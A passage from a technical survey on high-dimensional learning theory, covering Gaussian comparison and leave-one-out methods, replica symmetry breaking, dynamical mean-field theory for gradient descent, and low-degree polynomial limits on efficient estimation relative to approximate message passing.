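The *convex Gaussian min-max theorem* allows a derivation that uses no algorithm. Introducing a multiplier vector s for the constraint that the predictions equal Xw turns the problem into a minimisation over w and a maximisation over s, in which the data matrix appears only in the term sᵀXw. One then separates the component of w along w⋆, because the labels depend on w⋆. After this, Gordon's comparison inequality allows sᵀXw to be replaced by ‖w‖⟨g, s⟩ + ‖s‖⟨h, w⟩, up to scaling, where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors. This leaves an optimisation over a few numbers, and setting its derivatives to zero gives the equations above.

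Without convexity, Gordon's inequality bounds the minimum from one side only. The theorem therefore needs a convex problem as well as Gaussian data, but it doesn't need a smooth loss or a proof that an iteration converges. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020) applies the theorem to classifiers and shows that the result agrees with the replica equations for ridge penalties and Gaussian weights.

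*Leave-one-out* arguments compare the trained model with one trained without example i. The second model is independent of xᵢ, so its prediction ω for that example is approximately Gaussian. Restoring the example moves the prediction to prox(ω), where prox is the proximal operator of the loss with step size v, and v is the trace of the inverse Hessian of the training objective divided by d. A similar comparison that removes one input variable gives the distribution of a single weight. These arguments require a proof that one example changes the fit only slightly, which usually needs a smooth loss and enough curvature in the objective, but they depend less on the data being exactly Gaussian.

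Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, note that all three methods give essentially the same equations for Gaussian data. They differ mainly in the models for which the arguments can be made rigorous. AMP also applies to Gaussian matrices with dependent entries, as *LASSO risk and phase transition under dependence* (2021) shows for the LASSO. For features that are far from Gaussian, all three usually need an additional universality argument.

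### When the loss is not convex

The equations for q, Q and v assume that adding one example moves the minimiser by a small, predictable amount. A non-convex training loss can have many minima that are far apart and almost equally good. One more example can then make a distant minimum the best one, and no single response v describes the change.

Physicists call this *replica symmetry breaking*, because the replica method's usual assumption of a single shared overlap fails. The overlap between two near-minimisers can then take many values, and describing them takes a function instead of a single number. Ignoring this can cause a substantial error. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the task is to maximise ½σᵀWσ/d over vectors σ of ±1 entries, where W is a symmetric Gaussian matrix. Assuming a single overlap gives a maximum of √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Giorgio Parisi proposed a formula for the correct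 limit, which Michel Talagrand proved, and Montanari quotes the limit as 0.763.

AMP's own stability gives a warning. A small random error in the iterate shrinks from step to step only if

α v² E[(∂g/∂ω)²] < 1.

Convex losses always satisfy this condition. For them, −v∂g/∂ω = vℓ″/(1 + vℓ″) lies between 0 and 1, so the average of its square is smaller than its average. Multiplying the latter by α gives vr = r/(r + λ), which is at most 1. Non-convex losses can violate the condition. Where the single-overlap description holds, *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025) proves the physicists' predictions correct.

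Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, analysed the remaining cases by asking what training error an efficient algorithm can reach, instead of where the global minimum lies. The data follow a multi-index model, and the student also depends on a fixed number of projections, like a small neural network. Its weight vectors have fixed length. The algorithm, called incremental AMP, works in two stages. With one projection on each side, it proceeds as follows:

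1. Ordinary AMP runs until it is close to a fixed point, at which the estimate has overlap q with the teacher and is still shorter than the required length.
2. Many small steps then extend the estimate to full length. Each step is perpendicular to everything before it, and the algorithm chooses its size in each coordinate from the history of that coordinate.

On a new example, the small steps add up to an ordinary random walk, which is independent of the label. On a training example, the algorithm can rescale each random increment by a factor 1 + φ, where φ depends on the label and the current prediction. The only constraint is that the average of φ² is at most 1/α. Larger steps help where the expected final loss is concave, and smaller steps where it is convex. Choosing φ to minimise the final loss is a stochastic control problem, and its solution gives the training error. For one projection,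 Montanari and Zhou derived a dual formula that resembles Parisi's but allows a larger class of functions.

The second stage lowers the training error without changing the overlap with the teacher, which alone determines the test error when the weights have fixed length. The 1/α limit also shows why this kind of overfitting shrinks as the data grow. For large enough α, and under conditions that make the teacher recoverable from unlimited data, the simple equations are correct again and the algorithm reaches the global minimum.

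Montanari and Zhou proved that no choice of steps within this two-stage class gives a lower training error. They expect that no polynomial-time algorithm does better, but have not proved it. They base this on related spin-glass models, for which researchers have proved matching limits on algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data.

They also compared the theory with projected gradient descent, which rescales the weights to the required length after each step. The teacher computed max(0, z) plus noise, and the student trained by maximising its correlation with the labels. The predictions came from a further limit in which α grows while the signal weakens in proportion. In simulations with d = 100 and α = 200, averaged over 100 runs, gradient descent reached a training error and overlap close to the predictions. Gradient descent and the two-stage algorithm both had a clearly higher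 test error than Bayes-optimal AMP, especially when the signal was weak. The gap widened when the student used the wrong activation function with a larger quadratic or cubic part.

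## Exact descriptions of gradient descent

The fixed-point equations describe the weights at the end of training. In practice, training often stops earlier, and with a non-convex loss the final weights depend on the path taken. Predicting the test error during training requires the distribution of the weights after every step. Gradient descent multiplies by X and Xᵀ in turn, as AMP does, but it has no Onsager terms, so state evolution does not apply to it directly.

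### Gradient descent as AMP in other variables

Take a network with k hidden units and a fixed second layer. Its first-layer weights form a d × k matrix ŵ, and the loss on an example depends on the input only through k projections, one row of p = Xŵ. Write ℓ′(y, p) for the gradient of the loss with respect to these projections. Gradient descent with step size γ is then

ŵᵗ⁺¹ = ŵᵗ − γXᵀℓ′(y, pᵗ), with pᵗ = Xŵᵗ.

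Suppose that k = 1 and that ŵ⁰ does not depend on the data. The missing Onsager terms appear in the first two steps:

1. The projections p⁰ = Xŵ⁰ are Gaussian, so they need no correction.
2. The gradient Xᵀℓ′(y, p⁰) contains c₀ŵ⁰, where c₀ is α times the average derivative of ℓ′ with respect to p. AMP would subtract this term, which leaves the iterate a¹ = −γ(Xᵀℓ′(y, p⁰) − c₀ŵ⁰). Gradient descent keeps it, so ŵ¹ = (1 − γc₀)ŵ⁰ + a¹.
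3. The new projections Xŵ¹ contain −γℓ′(y, p⁰), the trace that each example left in the weights at the previous step. AMP would remove it and keep h¹ = Xŵ¹ + γℓ′(y, p⁰). Gradient descent keeps it, so p¹ = h¹ − γℓ′(y, p⁰).

In both cases the gradient descent iterate is a simple function of AMP iterates, applied to each row separately. The functions in AMP can use all earlier iterates, so they can add back the correction terms that AMP subtracts. Lovig (2025) points out in *For the Love of Message Passing* that this works at every step because the coefficients of these terms depend only on earlier steps and converge to fixed numbers as the problem size grows.

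*The estimation error of general first order methods* (Celentano, Montanari and Wu, 2020) proved the equivalence for any algorithm that only multiplies by X or Xᵀ and applies a Lipschitz function to each row of the current and earlier iterates. This class includes momentum methods, the proximal gradient method for the LASSO and power iteration with thresholding. The reduction also leads to a lower bound on the error of all such methods, which the next section covers. *Statistically Optimal First Order Algorithms* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proved this bound more simply and extended it to non-separable functions.

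### One weight and one example

The state evolution of the AMP version also describes gradient descent, but it must keep track of all earlier steps. Physicists had long used equations of this type to study spin glasses, calling them *dynamical mean-field theory*. For a model with one hidden unit, f(⟨x, w⟩), and the squared loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the projection p = ⟨x, w⟩ is ℓ′(y, p) = (f(p) − y)f′(p). The equations follow two random variables. Wₜ has the distribution of a randomly chosen weight after t steps, and Pₜ has the distribution of the projection of a randomly chosen training example with label Y.

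- Pₜ = Hₜ − γ Σₛ<ₜ R(t,s) ℓ′(Y, Pₛ)
- Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − γ[Σₛ≤ₜ M(t,s) Wₛ + mₜW⋆] + Uₜ

Here W⋆ is the teacher's weight, and Hₜ and Uₜ are Gaussian with mean zero. The remaining quantities are ordinary numbers:

- The *correlation functions* are the covariances of the Gaussian terms. The covariance of Hₜ and Hₛ is C(t,s) = E[WₜWₛ], the limit of ⟨ŵᵗ, ŵˢ⟩/d. The covariance of Hₜ with the teacher's projection Z is the overlap E[WₜW⋆]. The covariance of Uₜ and Uₛ is αγ²E[ℓ′(Y, Pₜ)ℓ′(Y, Pₛ)].
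- The *response functions* measure how much a small push at step s still matters at step t. R(t,s) is the average derivative of Wₜ with respect to Uₛ. M(t,s) is α times the average derivative of ℓ′(Y, Pₜ) with respect to Hₛ, and mₜ is the same with respect to Z.

The quantities at step t + 1 depend only on those at steps 0 to t, so one can solve the equations step by step. The number of unknowns grows like t² but does not depend on d. For a nonlinear f, one can estimate the averages by simulating many copies of the two scalar processes.

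For linear regression the averages have closed forms. With α = 2, ρ = 1 and σ² = 0.2, as in the worked example for AMP, the first step from zero with γ = 1/4 gives W₁ = ½W⋆ + U₀, where U₀ has variance 0.15. The excess error is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4, so the squared error on new labels is 0.6. On the training set P₁ = H₁ + ¼Y, so each example's prediction includes a quarter of its own label, and the training error is only 0.325.

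| Step | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.469 |
| 9 | 0.110 | 0.355 |
| limit | 0.100 | 0.400 |

With more data (larger α, with γα fixed), the memory terms shrink like 1/α and the noise Uₜ shrinks like 1/√α, so the dynamics approach gradient descent on the expected loss.

### Proofs and their limits

Celentano, Cheng and Montanari proved the equations for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data* (2021). In these equations, integrals over earlier times replace the sums over earlier steps. They cut time into short steps, applied the reduction to AMP, and showed that the discrete equations converge as the steps shrink. The main difficulty was proving this convergence, which they did with a contraction argument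 that also shows that the equations have exactly one solution.

Their theorem holds for any fixed number of hidden units and for data with independent subgaussian entries, so random-sign entries give the same result as Gaussian entries. It requires the gradient ℓ′ to be Lipschitz, which excludes, for example, the squared loss with a quadratic activation, whose gradient is cubic. The same argument covers ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size.

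Celentano and colleagues also showed that if the solution converges exponentially fast, its limit satisfies a closed set of equations. For convex losses, these equations are equivalent to those for the trained model. Celentano and colleagues proved exponential convergence for convex losses with a ridge penalty, and for strongly convex losses without a ridge penalty when α > 1. In the regression example, the limiting equations give the least-squares test error of 0.4. For non-convex losses, the conditions for exponential convergence are an open question, and physicists also expect other kinds of long-run behaviour.

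Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs a separate argument because each step uses only part of the data. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues, 2022) analyzes SGD in which each example enters each batch independently with a fixed probability b. The gradient in the equations then carries a random factor, 1/b if the example is in the batch and 0 if not, so an example's memory term contains only the steps at which the algorithm used it. The proof applies Bolthausen's conditioning technique directly to gradient descent, without going through AMP. It also covers momentum, Nesterov acceleration, added thermal noise and Gaussian inputs with a general well-behaved covariance. Because b is fixed, the batch grows with the data set, so the theorem does not cover a constant batch size, such as 128, as n grows.

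To show where the memory comes from, Gerbelot and colleagues first analysed gradient descent that draws a new data matrix at every step. Each step then multiplies the weight by a number and adds Gaussian noise independent of the past, and the response functions disappear. A single simulation with n = 50 and d = 100 already matched this prediction almost perfectly. Reusing data complicates the analysis, but Celentano and colleagues report that later studies built on their theorem found a benefit. In those studies, gradient descent and SGD with repeated examples can learn multi-index models from substantially fewer samples than SGD that uses each example once.

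Like the original state evolution theorem, all these results fix the number of steps, or the length of time, before n and d go to infinity, so they do not cover phase retrieval from a random start. Celentano and colleagues report, however, that two recent papers on multi-index models used the equations to analyse learning beyond a fixed length of time. The results also keep the step size fixed as d grows, so they exclude the single very large step discussed in a later section.

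### When learning and overfitting happen

In the regression example, the test error reaches its minimum at step 9 and then rises to 0.4, while the training error hardly changes. The rise is delayed because gradient descent fits the weights slowly along some eigenvectors of XᵀX. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue x, each step closes a fraction γx of the remaining distance to the least-squares solution. This fraction is one half at x = 2 but only 4 percent at the smallest eigenvalue, about 0.17, so gradient descent needs dozens of steps to fit that direction. The noise in the least-squares solution has variance σ²/x, which is largest in that same direction. It is about 1.2 there, more than the variance of the weights. Gradient descent therefore fits most of the signal before it picks up much of the noise.

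The same separation occurs in networks that learn their features. Celentano and colleagues report that Montanari and Urbani (2025) applied dynamical mean-field theory to two-layer networks of growing width and found that feature learning decouples from overfitting when the network is large. Lovig derives the mean-field equations for such a network when gradient descent trains both layers on the squared loss. The network's output is the average of k hidden units, each multiplied by a second-layer weight, and k grows only after n and d have gone to infinity.

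In these equations, overfitting comes from the response terms R. If R were zero, Pₜ would equal Hₜ, a training example would look like a new one, and the training and test errors would be equal at all times. The gap between them depends on how quickly the response terms build up. Earlier work on Gaussian mixtures, which Celentano and colleagues cite, used heuristically derived equations to show how overfitting depends on the initialisation and on when training stops.

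### Decoupled Descent

If the response terms cause the gap, an algorithm could cancel them during training. Lovig (2026), in *Decoupled Descent*, does this by putting the Onsager terms into gradient descent and leaving them there. With gᵗ = ℓ′(y, hᵗ), the basic version is

- hᵗ = Xŵᵗ + γ Σₛ<ₜ gˢ;
- ŵᵗ⁺¹ = ŵᵗ − γ(Xᵀgᵗ − cₜŵᵗ), where cₜ is α times the average derivative of gᵗ with respect to hᵗ.

With several hidden units cₜ is a k × k matrix. Ordinary gradient steps, evaluated at hᵗ, train the second layer.

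The first correction adds back all of an example's earlier gradients, which removes the example's influence on its own projections. The second removes the part of the gradient that merely reflects the current weights. The result is an AMP algorithm, and the rows of hᵗ have the same distribution as the projections of new inputs. The average training loss computed from hᵗ therefore converges to the test error at every step. The raw predictions Xŵᵗ still contain each example's own influence, so the loss computed from them need not converge to the test error.

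In the regression example, the corrected projections after the first step are h¹ = Xŵ¹ − ¼y. Their mean squared error on the training labels is 0.6, equal to the test error, whereas the training error of plain gradient descent is 0.325. The test error can still rise in later steps, however. The algorithm subtracts the term cₜŵᵗ, which makes the weights settle in plain gradient descent. Without it the weights keep growing, and the test error is 0.6 again after the second step and about 1.08 after the third. Lovig's expansion for small step sizes also contains a term that can raise the test error. A damped version addresses this by multiplying ŵᵗ by a factor below 1 at each step and discounting older gradients in the running sum by the same factor.

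The theorem covers a narrower setting than that example. The inputs come from a Gaussian mixture with a fixed number J of clusters. An input from cluster j is μⱼ/d plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/d per entry, where ‖μⱼ‖² grows like d. The label may depend on the cluster but not on the noise. The first layer has a fixed number of units, the initial weights are independent of the data, the update functions are bounded and Lipschitz, and the number of steps is fixed.

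Under these assumptions no validation set is necessary. One can choose the stopping time, the step size or the width by the training error and use every example for training. Lovig tested the idea on three classification tasks, in each case against full-batch gradient descent:

- **XOR.** Four clusters sit at (v, v), (−v, −v), (−v, v) and (v, −v), and the first two share one label. The model is a sigmoid of the product of two projections, with n = d = 1000 and γ = 0.05. Every entry of v equals a signal strength of 1, 4 or 8. At strength 1, gradient descent overfitted, while both errors of Decoupled Descent stayed near log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of an uninformed guess. At strength 4 it reached a lower test error than gradient descent, and at strength 8 the two performed alike. In a further run at strength 4, a damping factor of 0.9 worked better than 1 or 0.8, and the training error alone was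 enough to see it.
- **Noisy MNIST.** The task is to tell handwritten zeros from eights, with n = 800 and d = 784. Lovig scaled the images down and added noise that takes three values, with variance 1/d. The networks had 3, 9 or 27 hidden units. Training and test error agreed at all three widths, although the noise was not Gaussian and digits do not form a few tight clusters.
- **CIFAR-10 embeddings.** Here the inputs are 512-dimensional features of cat and dog photographs from a pretrained ResNet-18 network, with 800 training examples and five hidden units. Lovig tried the features with simple rescaling and with two kinds of whitening, which removes correlations between coordinates. Decoupled Descent narrowed the gap between training and test error in comparison with gradient descent, but the match was not exact.

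Of the three results, the CIFAR-10 one is the most informative about practical use, because it is the only one without added independent noise. Real features have correlations that the standard Onsager term does not account for, and Lovig suggests trying corrections designed for other matrix ensembles next. The algorithm also needs the full data set at every step, and computing the average derivative can make a step up to about k times slower.

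## Whether approximate message passing is the best efficient algorithm

In a hard phase, AMP with posterior-mean denoisers (Bayes AMP) does not reach the lowest error achievable from the data. Many researchers believe that no other fast algorithm does better. In *Fundamental Barriers to High-Dimensional Regression with Convex Penalties*, Celentano and Montanari (2019) conjectured this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise and weights drawn independently from a known distribution with finite variance. Under their conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm has a lower mean squared error than Bayes AMP in the proportional limit. Similar conjectures exist for low-rank estimation. If these conjectures are true, the thresholds at which AMP fails are properties of the learning problems rather than of one algorithm.

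Theorems give both the Bayes-optimal error and AMP's error in many of these problems, so the gap between them is established. It is still a conjecture that no other polynomial-time algorithm does better than AMP. Standard complexity assumptions, such as P ≠ NP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 3-SAT, offer little help in proving it because they concern the hardest possible inputs, and the inputs here are random. Researchers have instead proved lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms, and those classes have grown steadily.

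### Convex penalties and first-order methods

Least squares with a convex penalty is the usual practical alternative to AMP. Celentano and Montanari compared it with Bayes AMP on noiseless regression with d = 2000 and n = 740, where 70 percent of the weights were 0, 15 percent were 0.2 and 15 percent were 1. Both methods used these proportions. The convex method searched the smallest convex set containing every rearrangement of the true weights for a vector that fits the labels, which is the tightest convex version of the problem. It never recovered the weights in 500 trials, and its median error was 17 percent of the weights' variance, while Bayes AMP recovered them exactly in 495 trials.

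Celentano and Montanari proved that no convex penalty that treats all coordinates alike can beat Bayes AMP, under a technical condition that the common penalties satisfy. In their second example, which has noise and weights of −1, 0 and 1, the best convex penalty matched AMP at α = 0.45, but both had errors well above the Bayes-optimal error. At α = 0.5 and 0.6, AMP beat the convex method but was not optimal. At α = 0.75, AMP was optimal at every noise level, and the convex method was not.

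A broader bound covers all first-order methods. Any such method is an AMP algorithm after a change of variables, so the question is which denoisers are best. Celentano and colleagues proved in 2020 that after t iterations the error per weight is at least the smallest possible error in estimating S from S + τₜZ, where τₜ comes from the state evolution of Bayes AMP. Some first-order methods come arbitrarily close to this bound. The posterior mean is the most accurate estimate at each step, and a more accurate estimate means less noise at the next, so using the posterior mean at every step also gives the lowest error after t iterations. The original proof used an equivalent estimation problem on a tree. Montanari and Wu later removed that step.

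Celentano and colleagues see the bound as evidence of a real computational barrier in sparse principal component analysis, the search for a high-variance direction with only m of its d entries nonzero. About m·log(d/m) samples are enough in principle, but every known efficient algorithm needs on the order of m².

The bound holds for a fixed number of iterations, which makes it weak when AMP starts with no information. In phase retrieval, no first-order method learns anything in a fixed number of steps, whatever α is. But a spectral start succeeds above α = 1/2, because computing an eigenvector takes a number of matrix-vector multiplications that grows like log d. A bound that also covers spectral methods must apply to a larger class of algorithms.

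### The spiked Wigner model and low-degree polynomials

The strongest results concern the low-rank problem introduced with the symmetric version of AMP, Y = (λ/d)w⋆w⋆ᵀ + W, which probabilists call the *spiked Wigner model*. W is again symmetric Gaussian noise, and the entries of w⋆ are independent draws from a known distribution. Bayes AMP follows the recursion

qₜ₊₁ = E[E[S | λ√qₜ S + Z]²],

which is the second equation of the GAMP recursion with signal strength r = λ²q. If the weights have a nonzero mean, the overlap grows from zero by itself and climbs to the first fixed point, q_AMP. If the mean is zero, one step multiplies a tiny overlap by λ², so AMP needs λ > 1 and a spectral start.

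*Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (Fu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) plots an example in which 95 percent of the weights are zero and the rest are positive or negative with equal probability. Up to λ = 1, AMP does no better than guessing. Its error then falls slightly before dropping abruptly at λ ≈ 1.0027. The Bayes-optimal error drops at a smaller λ, and the interval between the two drops is the hard phase.

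A *low-degree polynomial estimator* computes each output as a polynomial of degree at most D in the entries of Y. The coefficients may depend on d and on the distribution of the weights, but not on the data. For example, the sum of the first row of Y has degree 1, and each entry in the first row of Y² has degree 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most about d²ᴰ terms, so evaluating it term by term takes time d^O(D).

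Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains why degree of order log d is the usual stand-in for polynomial time. Suppose the noise eigenvalues of a d × d matrix M lie between −1 and 1, and a signal adds one eigenvalue at 1 + ε. The sum of the 2k-th powers of the eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree 2k in the entries of M. This sum is at most d without the signal and at least (1 + ε)²ᵏ with the signal, so it detects the signal once k > log d / (2 log(1 + ε)). For d = 10⁶ and ε = 0.1, that requires k = 73, or degree 146.

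Polynomials of fixed degree can approximate AMP run for a fixed number of steps, since polynomials can approximate its denoisers. Low-degree polynomials can also approximate most spectral methods, at least when a clear gap separates the signal eigenvalue from the rest.

### From constant degree to degree o(d)

*Equivalence of Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials in Rank-One Matrix Estimation* (Montanari and Wein, 2022) proves that for weights with nonzero mean, no polynomial of constant degree has a lower limiting error than Bayes AMP. The proof represents each polynomial as a sum over small graphs. For instance, the product Y₁₂Y₂₃ corresponds to a path from vertex 1 to vertex 3. To estimate the first weight, it is enough to consider sums over all placements of a graph with vertex 1 held fixed.

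Counting powers of d shows which graphs matter. A connected graph with e edges and v vertices besides the root has about dᵛ placements. Each edge contributes a signal of order 1/d and noise of order 1/√d, so the sum has a signal of order d^(v−e) and noise of order d^((v−e)/2). In a tree v = e, so the signal and noise are comparable. Each additional cycle lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √d, so only trees contribute in the limit. AMP can evaluate any combination of trees by passing partial sums from the leaves to the root. Since Bayes AMP is optimal among AMP algorithms, this completes the proof.

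The argument fails when the degree grows with d, because the number of graphs with cycles also grows and their small contributions can add up. Comparing the two classes at constant degree is also uninformative for zero-mean weights, because both do no better than guessing.

Li (2026), in *Almost Sharp Equivalence between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials*, extended the result to every degree that grows more slowly than d^(1/60), again for a nonzero mean and for distributions without heavy tails. The hard step is bounding the mean square of a polynomial f(Y) from below. An older method averages f over the signal before squaring. The resulting bound is nearly tight when the polynomial can learn almost nothing about the signal, but too weak when it learns part of it. Li averages only over what remains uncertain after an auxiliary observation √r w⋆ + Gaussian noise. Setting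 r = 0 gives the older bound, and r = ∞ gives only that the error is at least zero. Li sets r = λ²q_AMP, which makes the auxiliary observation equivalent to the input that Bayes AMP's denoiser receives at its fixed point.

For a signal of zeros and ones, even the sharper version of Li's bound is vacuous at degree 1 until d exceeds about 5 × 10³⁰, though Li did not try to optimise the exponents.

Fu and colleagues reached the natural limit of this approach in November 2026. They measure the error in estimating the matrix w⋆w⋆ᵀ, since the data cannot distinguish w⋆ from −w⋆ when the weights are symmetric about zero. Per entry, Bayes AMP has a limiting error of 1 − q_AMP². For weights whose distribution has Gaussian-like tails, with zero or nonzero mean, they proved two results:

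- If the recursion has slope below 1 at q_AMP, no sequence of polynomials of degree o(d) has a smaller limiting error than Bayes AMP.
- For every ε > 0, some polynomial comes within ε of Bayes AMP's error. Its degree is a constant if the mean is nonzero and a constant times log d if the mean is zero.

The slope condition means that a small disturbance to the overlap shrinks at each step. For any given shape of the weight distribution, it holds at almost every λ. It fails at special points, such as the λ where AMP's error jumps. At those points, Fu and colleagues could exclude only degrees below order d^(1/5). They are unsure how hard the problem is there, because a tiny change in λ changes AMP's error greatly.

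The degree bound o(d) is essentially the best possible, because Fu and colleagues also show that, for bounded weights and almost every λ, polynomials of degree proportional to d come arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal error. If degree D corresponds to a running time of about d^D, beating AMP takes nearly exponential time, not much less than the time needed to sum over all possible weight vectors.

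### Certificates from duality

Among polynomials of degree at most D, the best estimator of a quantity x is the projection of x onto the space of such polynomials. Computing the projection is difficult because no convenient orthogonal basis exists for the distribution of Y. Fu and colleagues avoid it by looking for a random variable u that satisfies

E[u f(Y)] = E[x f(Y)] for every polynomial f of degree at most D.

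For any such u,

E[(x − f(Y))²] = E[x²] − E[u²] + E[(u − f(Y))²] ≥ E[x²] − E[u²].

A single valid u with a small mean square therefore bounds the error of all the polynomials. This u can depend on the signal and the noise separately, whereas an estimator has access only to Y.

For example, let y = x + z be a single measurement, where x is ±1 with equal probability and z is standard Gaussian, and allow only linear estimators. Both u = x and u = z satisfy the condition and have mean square 1, so each gives only the trivial bound that the error is at least 0. Their average (x + z)/2 also satisfies the condition and has mean square 1/2, so the error is at least 1/2, which the estimator y/2 achieves.

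The best u is always the best polynomial. Since AMP is expected to be nearly optimal, Fu and colleagues took the leading part of u from it. They wrote u as a sum over graphs of orthogonal polynomials in the noise, with coefficients that depend on the weights. For a tree, the coefficient is a product over vertices, and a vertex with r children contributes the average r-th derivative of AMP's denoiser. These terms satisfy the conditions for trees exactly, and their mean square matches AMP's accuracy, which is enough to prove the result for constant degree.

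Copying the terms with cycles from AMP gives coefficients that violate the conditions, so Fu and colleagues built theirs with a recursion instead. The hard part of the proof is keeping the total size of these coefficients small up to degree o(d). Unlike Montanari and Wein's argument, this proof does not use any earlier theorem about AMP, so it may transfer to other models. It does not yet cover regression, where the sharp bounds described above concern convex penalties and first-order methods.

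### The connection to energy barriers

Physicists also explain hardness by the fact that an algorithm that samples from the posterior by small random moves can get stuck if it must pass through overlaps with very little posterior probability to reach the truth. The Franz–Parisi potential at overlap q is the average, over the data, of minus the logarithm of the posterior weight of all candidates with that overlap with the truth. Where the potential rises with q, the algorithm must move to less probable overlaps to get closer to the truth.

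Tsirkas, Wang and Zadik (2026), in *The monotonicity of the Franz-Parisi potential*, proved that a simplified version of this criterion matches the limits of low-degree polynomials. Their setting is a signal in additive Gaussian noise with signal-to-noise ratio snr. The simplified ("annealed") potential is computed by averaging before taking the logarithm, which leaves −snr·q − log p(q), where p(q) is the density of the overlap between two independent draws from the prior. This potential rises wherever p falls faster than exp(−snr·q).

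For a given degree D, let q(D) be the overlap that two such draws exceed with probability e^(−D). If the potential rises at q(D), no polynomial of degree D reaches a squared correlation above q(D), and if it falls there, some polynomial does. This equivalence holds up to powers of log d, for degrees no larger than a power of log d and for priors that satisfy a positivity condition. The result is much less precise than the theorem of Fu and colleagues, which determines the exact error, but it covers more problems, including tensor versions of the spiked model and sparse clustering.

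The simplification is essential because, in sparse tensor estimation with entries of 0 and 1, the original potential predicts hardness well inside a region where efficient algorithms succeed. Tsirkas and colleagues conclude that the exact physical quantity does not always predict hardness better than the simplified one.

### Problems where other algorithms beat AMP

Replacing the spiked matrix with a three-way array makes AMP suboptimal. In *tensor PCA* the observation is T = λ x⊗x⊗x + G, where x is a hidden unit vector of length d and G has independent standard Gaussian entries. An AMP step multiplies the array by the current estimate twice, so the signal in the new vector is proportional to the square of the estimate's overlap with x. A random starting estimate has overlap about 1/√d. The new vector then has a component of about λ/d along x and noise of length √d, so its overlap with x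 is about λ/d^(3/2). This exceeds the starting overlap only if λ is above order d.

A spectral method does better by unfolding the array into a d × d² matrix A and computing the leading eigenvector of AAᵀ. The signal contributes λ²xxᵀ. The noise contributes about d² times the identity, which does not affect the eigenvectors, plus fluctuations of size d^(3/2). The method works once λ² exceeds those fluctuations, so λ must be above order d^(3/4). When λ is between d^(3/4) and d, the spectral method succeeds but AMP from a random start fails.

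The matrix AAᵀ combines pairs of measurements that share two indices, while AMP tracks only one number per coordinate. Montanari and Wein say that AMP therefore fails to capture higher-order correlations between variables. According to Wein, an algorithm based on the Kikuchi free energy from statistical physics closes the gap by tracking groups of variables. Low-degree polynomials include the spectral method, so analyzing them gives the correct prediction here.

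Other polynomial-time algorithms also outperform AMP on the planted clique problem, where the task is to find k mutually connected vertices hidden in a random graph of N vertices. AMP succeeds in nearly linear time when k is above √(N/e) ≈ 0.61√N. The other algorithms succeed for k = ε√N with any fixed ε > 0, although their running time grows as ε shrinks. AMP has no setting that lets it find smaller cliques by running longer.

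Low-degree polynomials can also fail where message passing succeeds. In *broadcasting on trees*, a random label passes from the root of a tree down its branches with errors, and the task is to infer the root's label from the leaves. Belief propagation solves this problem optimally and efficiently, but low-degree polynomials fail below a certain signal strength. Since the two frameworks can disagree, their agreement on problems such as the spiked Wigner model is informative.

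### Noise and the limits of the low-degree heuristic

Some algorithms succeed where both frameworks predict hardness, by using exact algebraic structure in the data. One example has N binary unknowns and M random equations, each giving the parity of three unknowns. The task is to tell whether a hidden assignment satisfies all the equations or their right-hand sides are random. Low-degree polynomials fail when M is well below N^(3/2), but Gaussian elimination needs only somewhat more than N equations, and works by checking whether the system has a solution. If a small constant fraction of the equations is wrong, elimination fails, and researchers believe the problem becomes hard when M is below N^(3/2).

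Lattice reduction is similar. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm searches for short vectors among the integer combinations of given vectors, so it can find exact integer relations hidden in real-valued data. In Wein's example, a vector of ±1 entries is hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Low-degree polynomials succeed only when d is well below √n, while lattice reduction succeeds for every d up to n − 1. However, lattice reduction needs exact data. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) notes that such methods fail under a vanishing amount of random noise.

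Because of these cases, careful versions of the hardness conjecture require *noise-robustness*, meaning that they apply only to problems that still make sense after a small random corruption. Hard phases computed for noiseless labels, such as the one for the perceptron with ±1 weights, therefore have weaker support than those computed with noise.

Sam Hopkins stated a precise low-degree conjecture for detection in a 2018 thesis, in order to have a claim that could be refuted. It concerns tests that distinguish data with a hidden structure from data with independent entries, when the structure has no preferred ordering of the variables. The conjecture was that if polynomials of degree slightly above log N cannot tell the two apart, then no polynomial-time test can do so after noise replaces a small constant fraction of the entries. Wein observes that a proof would imply P ≠ NP, so nobody expected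 one soon.

The 2025 paper refuted the version of the conjecture for quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly longer than polynomial time, using a highly symmetric construction based on an error-correcting code. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) then gave a noisy parity problem that a polynomial-time algorithm solves even though low-degree bounds predict exponential hardness, but the problem lacks the symmetry that Hopkins required. In July 2026, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) disproved the standard version with a family of random graphs. Low-degree polynomials have no advantage in distinguishing these graphs from purely random ones, even before noise is added, but a test based on the rank of a matrix distinguishes them in linear time after each edge is independently resampled with a fixed probability. Noise-robustness and symmetry are therefore not enough to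 make the conjecture true, and nobody has yet found the condition that would make a general version true.

The counterexamples that still work when noise is added contain algebraic structure, such as an error-correcting code or an unusual matrix rank, designed so that polynomials cannot detect it. The spiked Wigner model has independent weights and Gaussian noise, and Fu and colleagues count it among the core problems for which they most expect the heuristic to hold. Their lower bound for polynomials is proved whether or not the heuristic holds, but extending it to all efficient algorithms still requires a judgement about which problems contain such structure.

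## Data matrices that are not Gaussian

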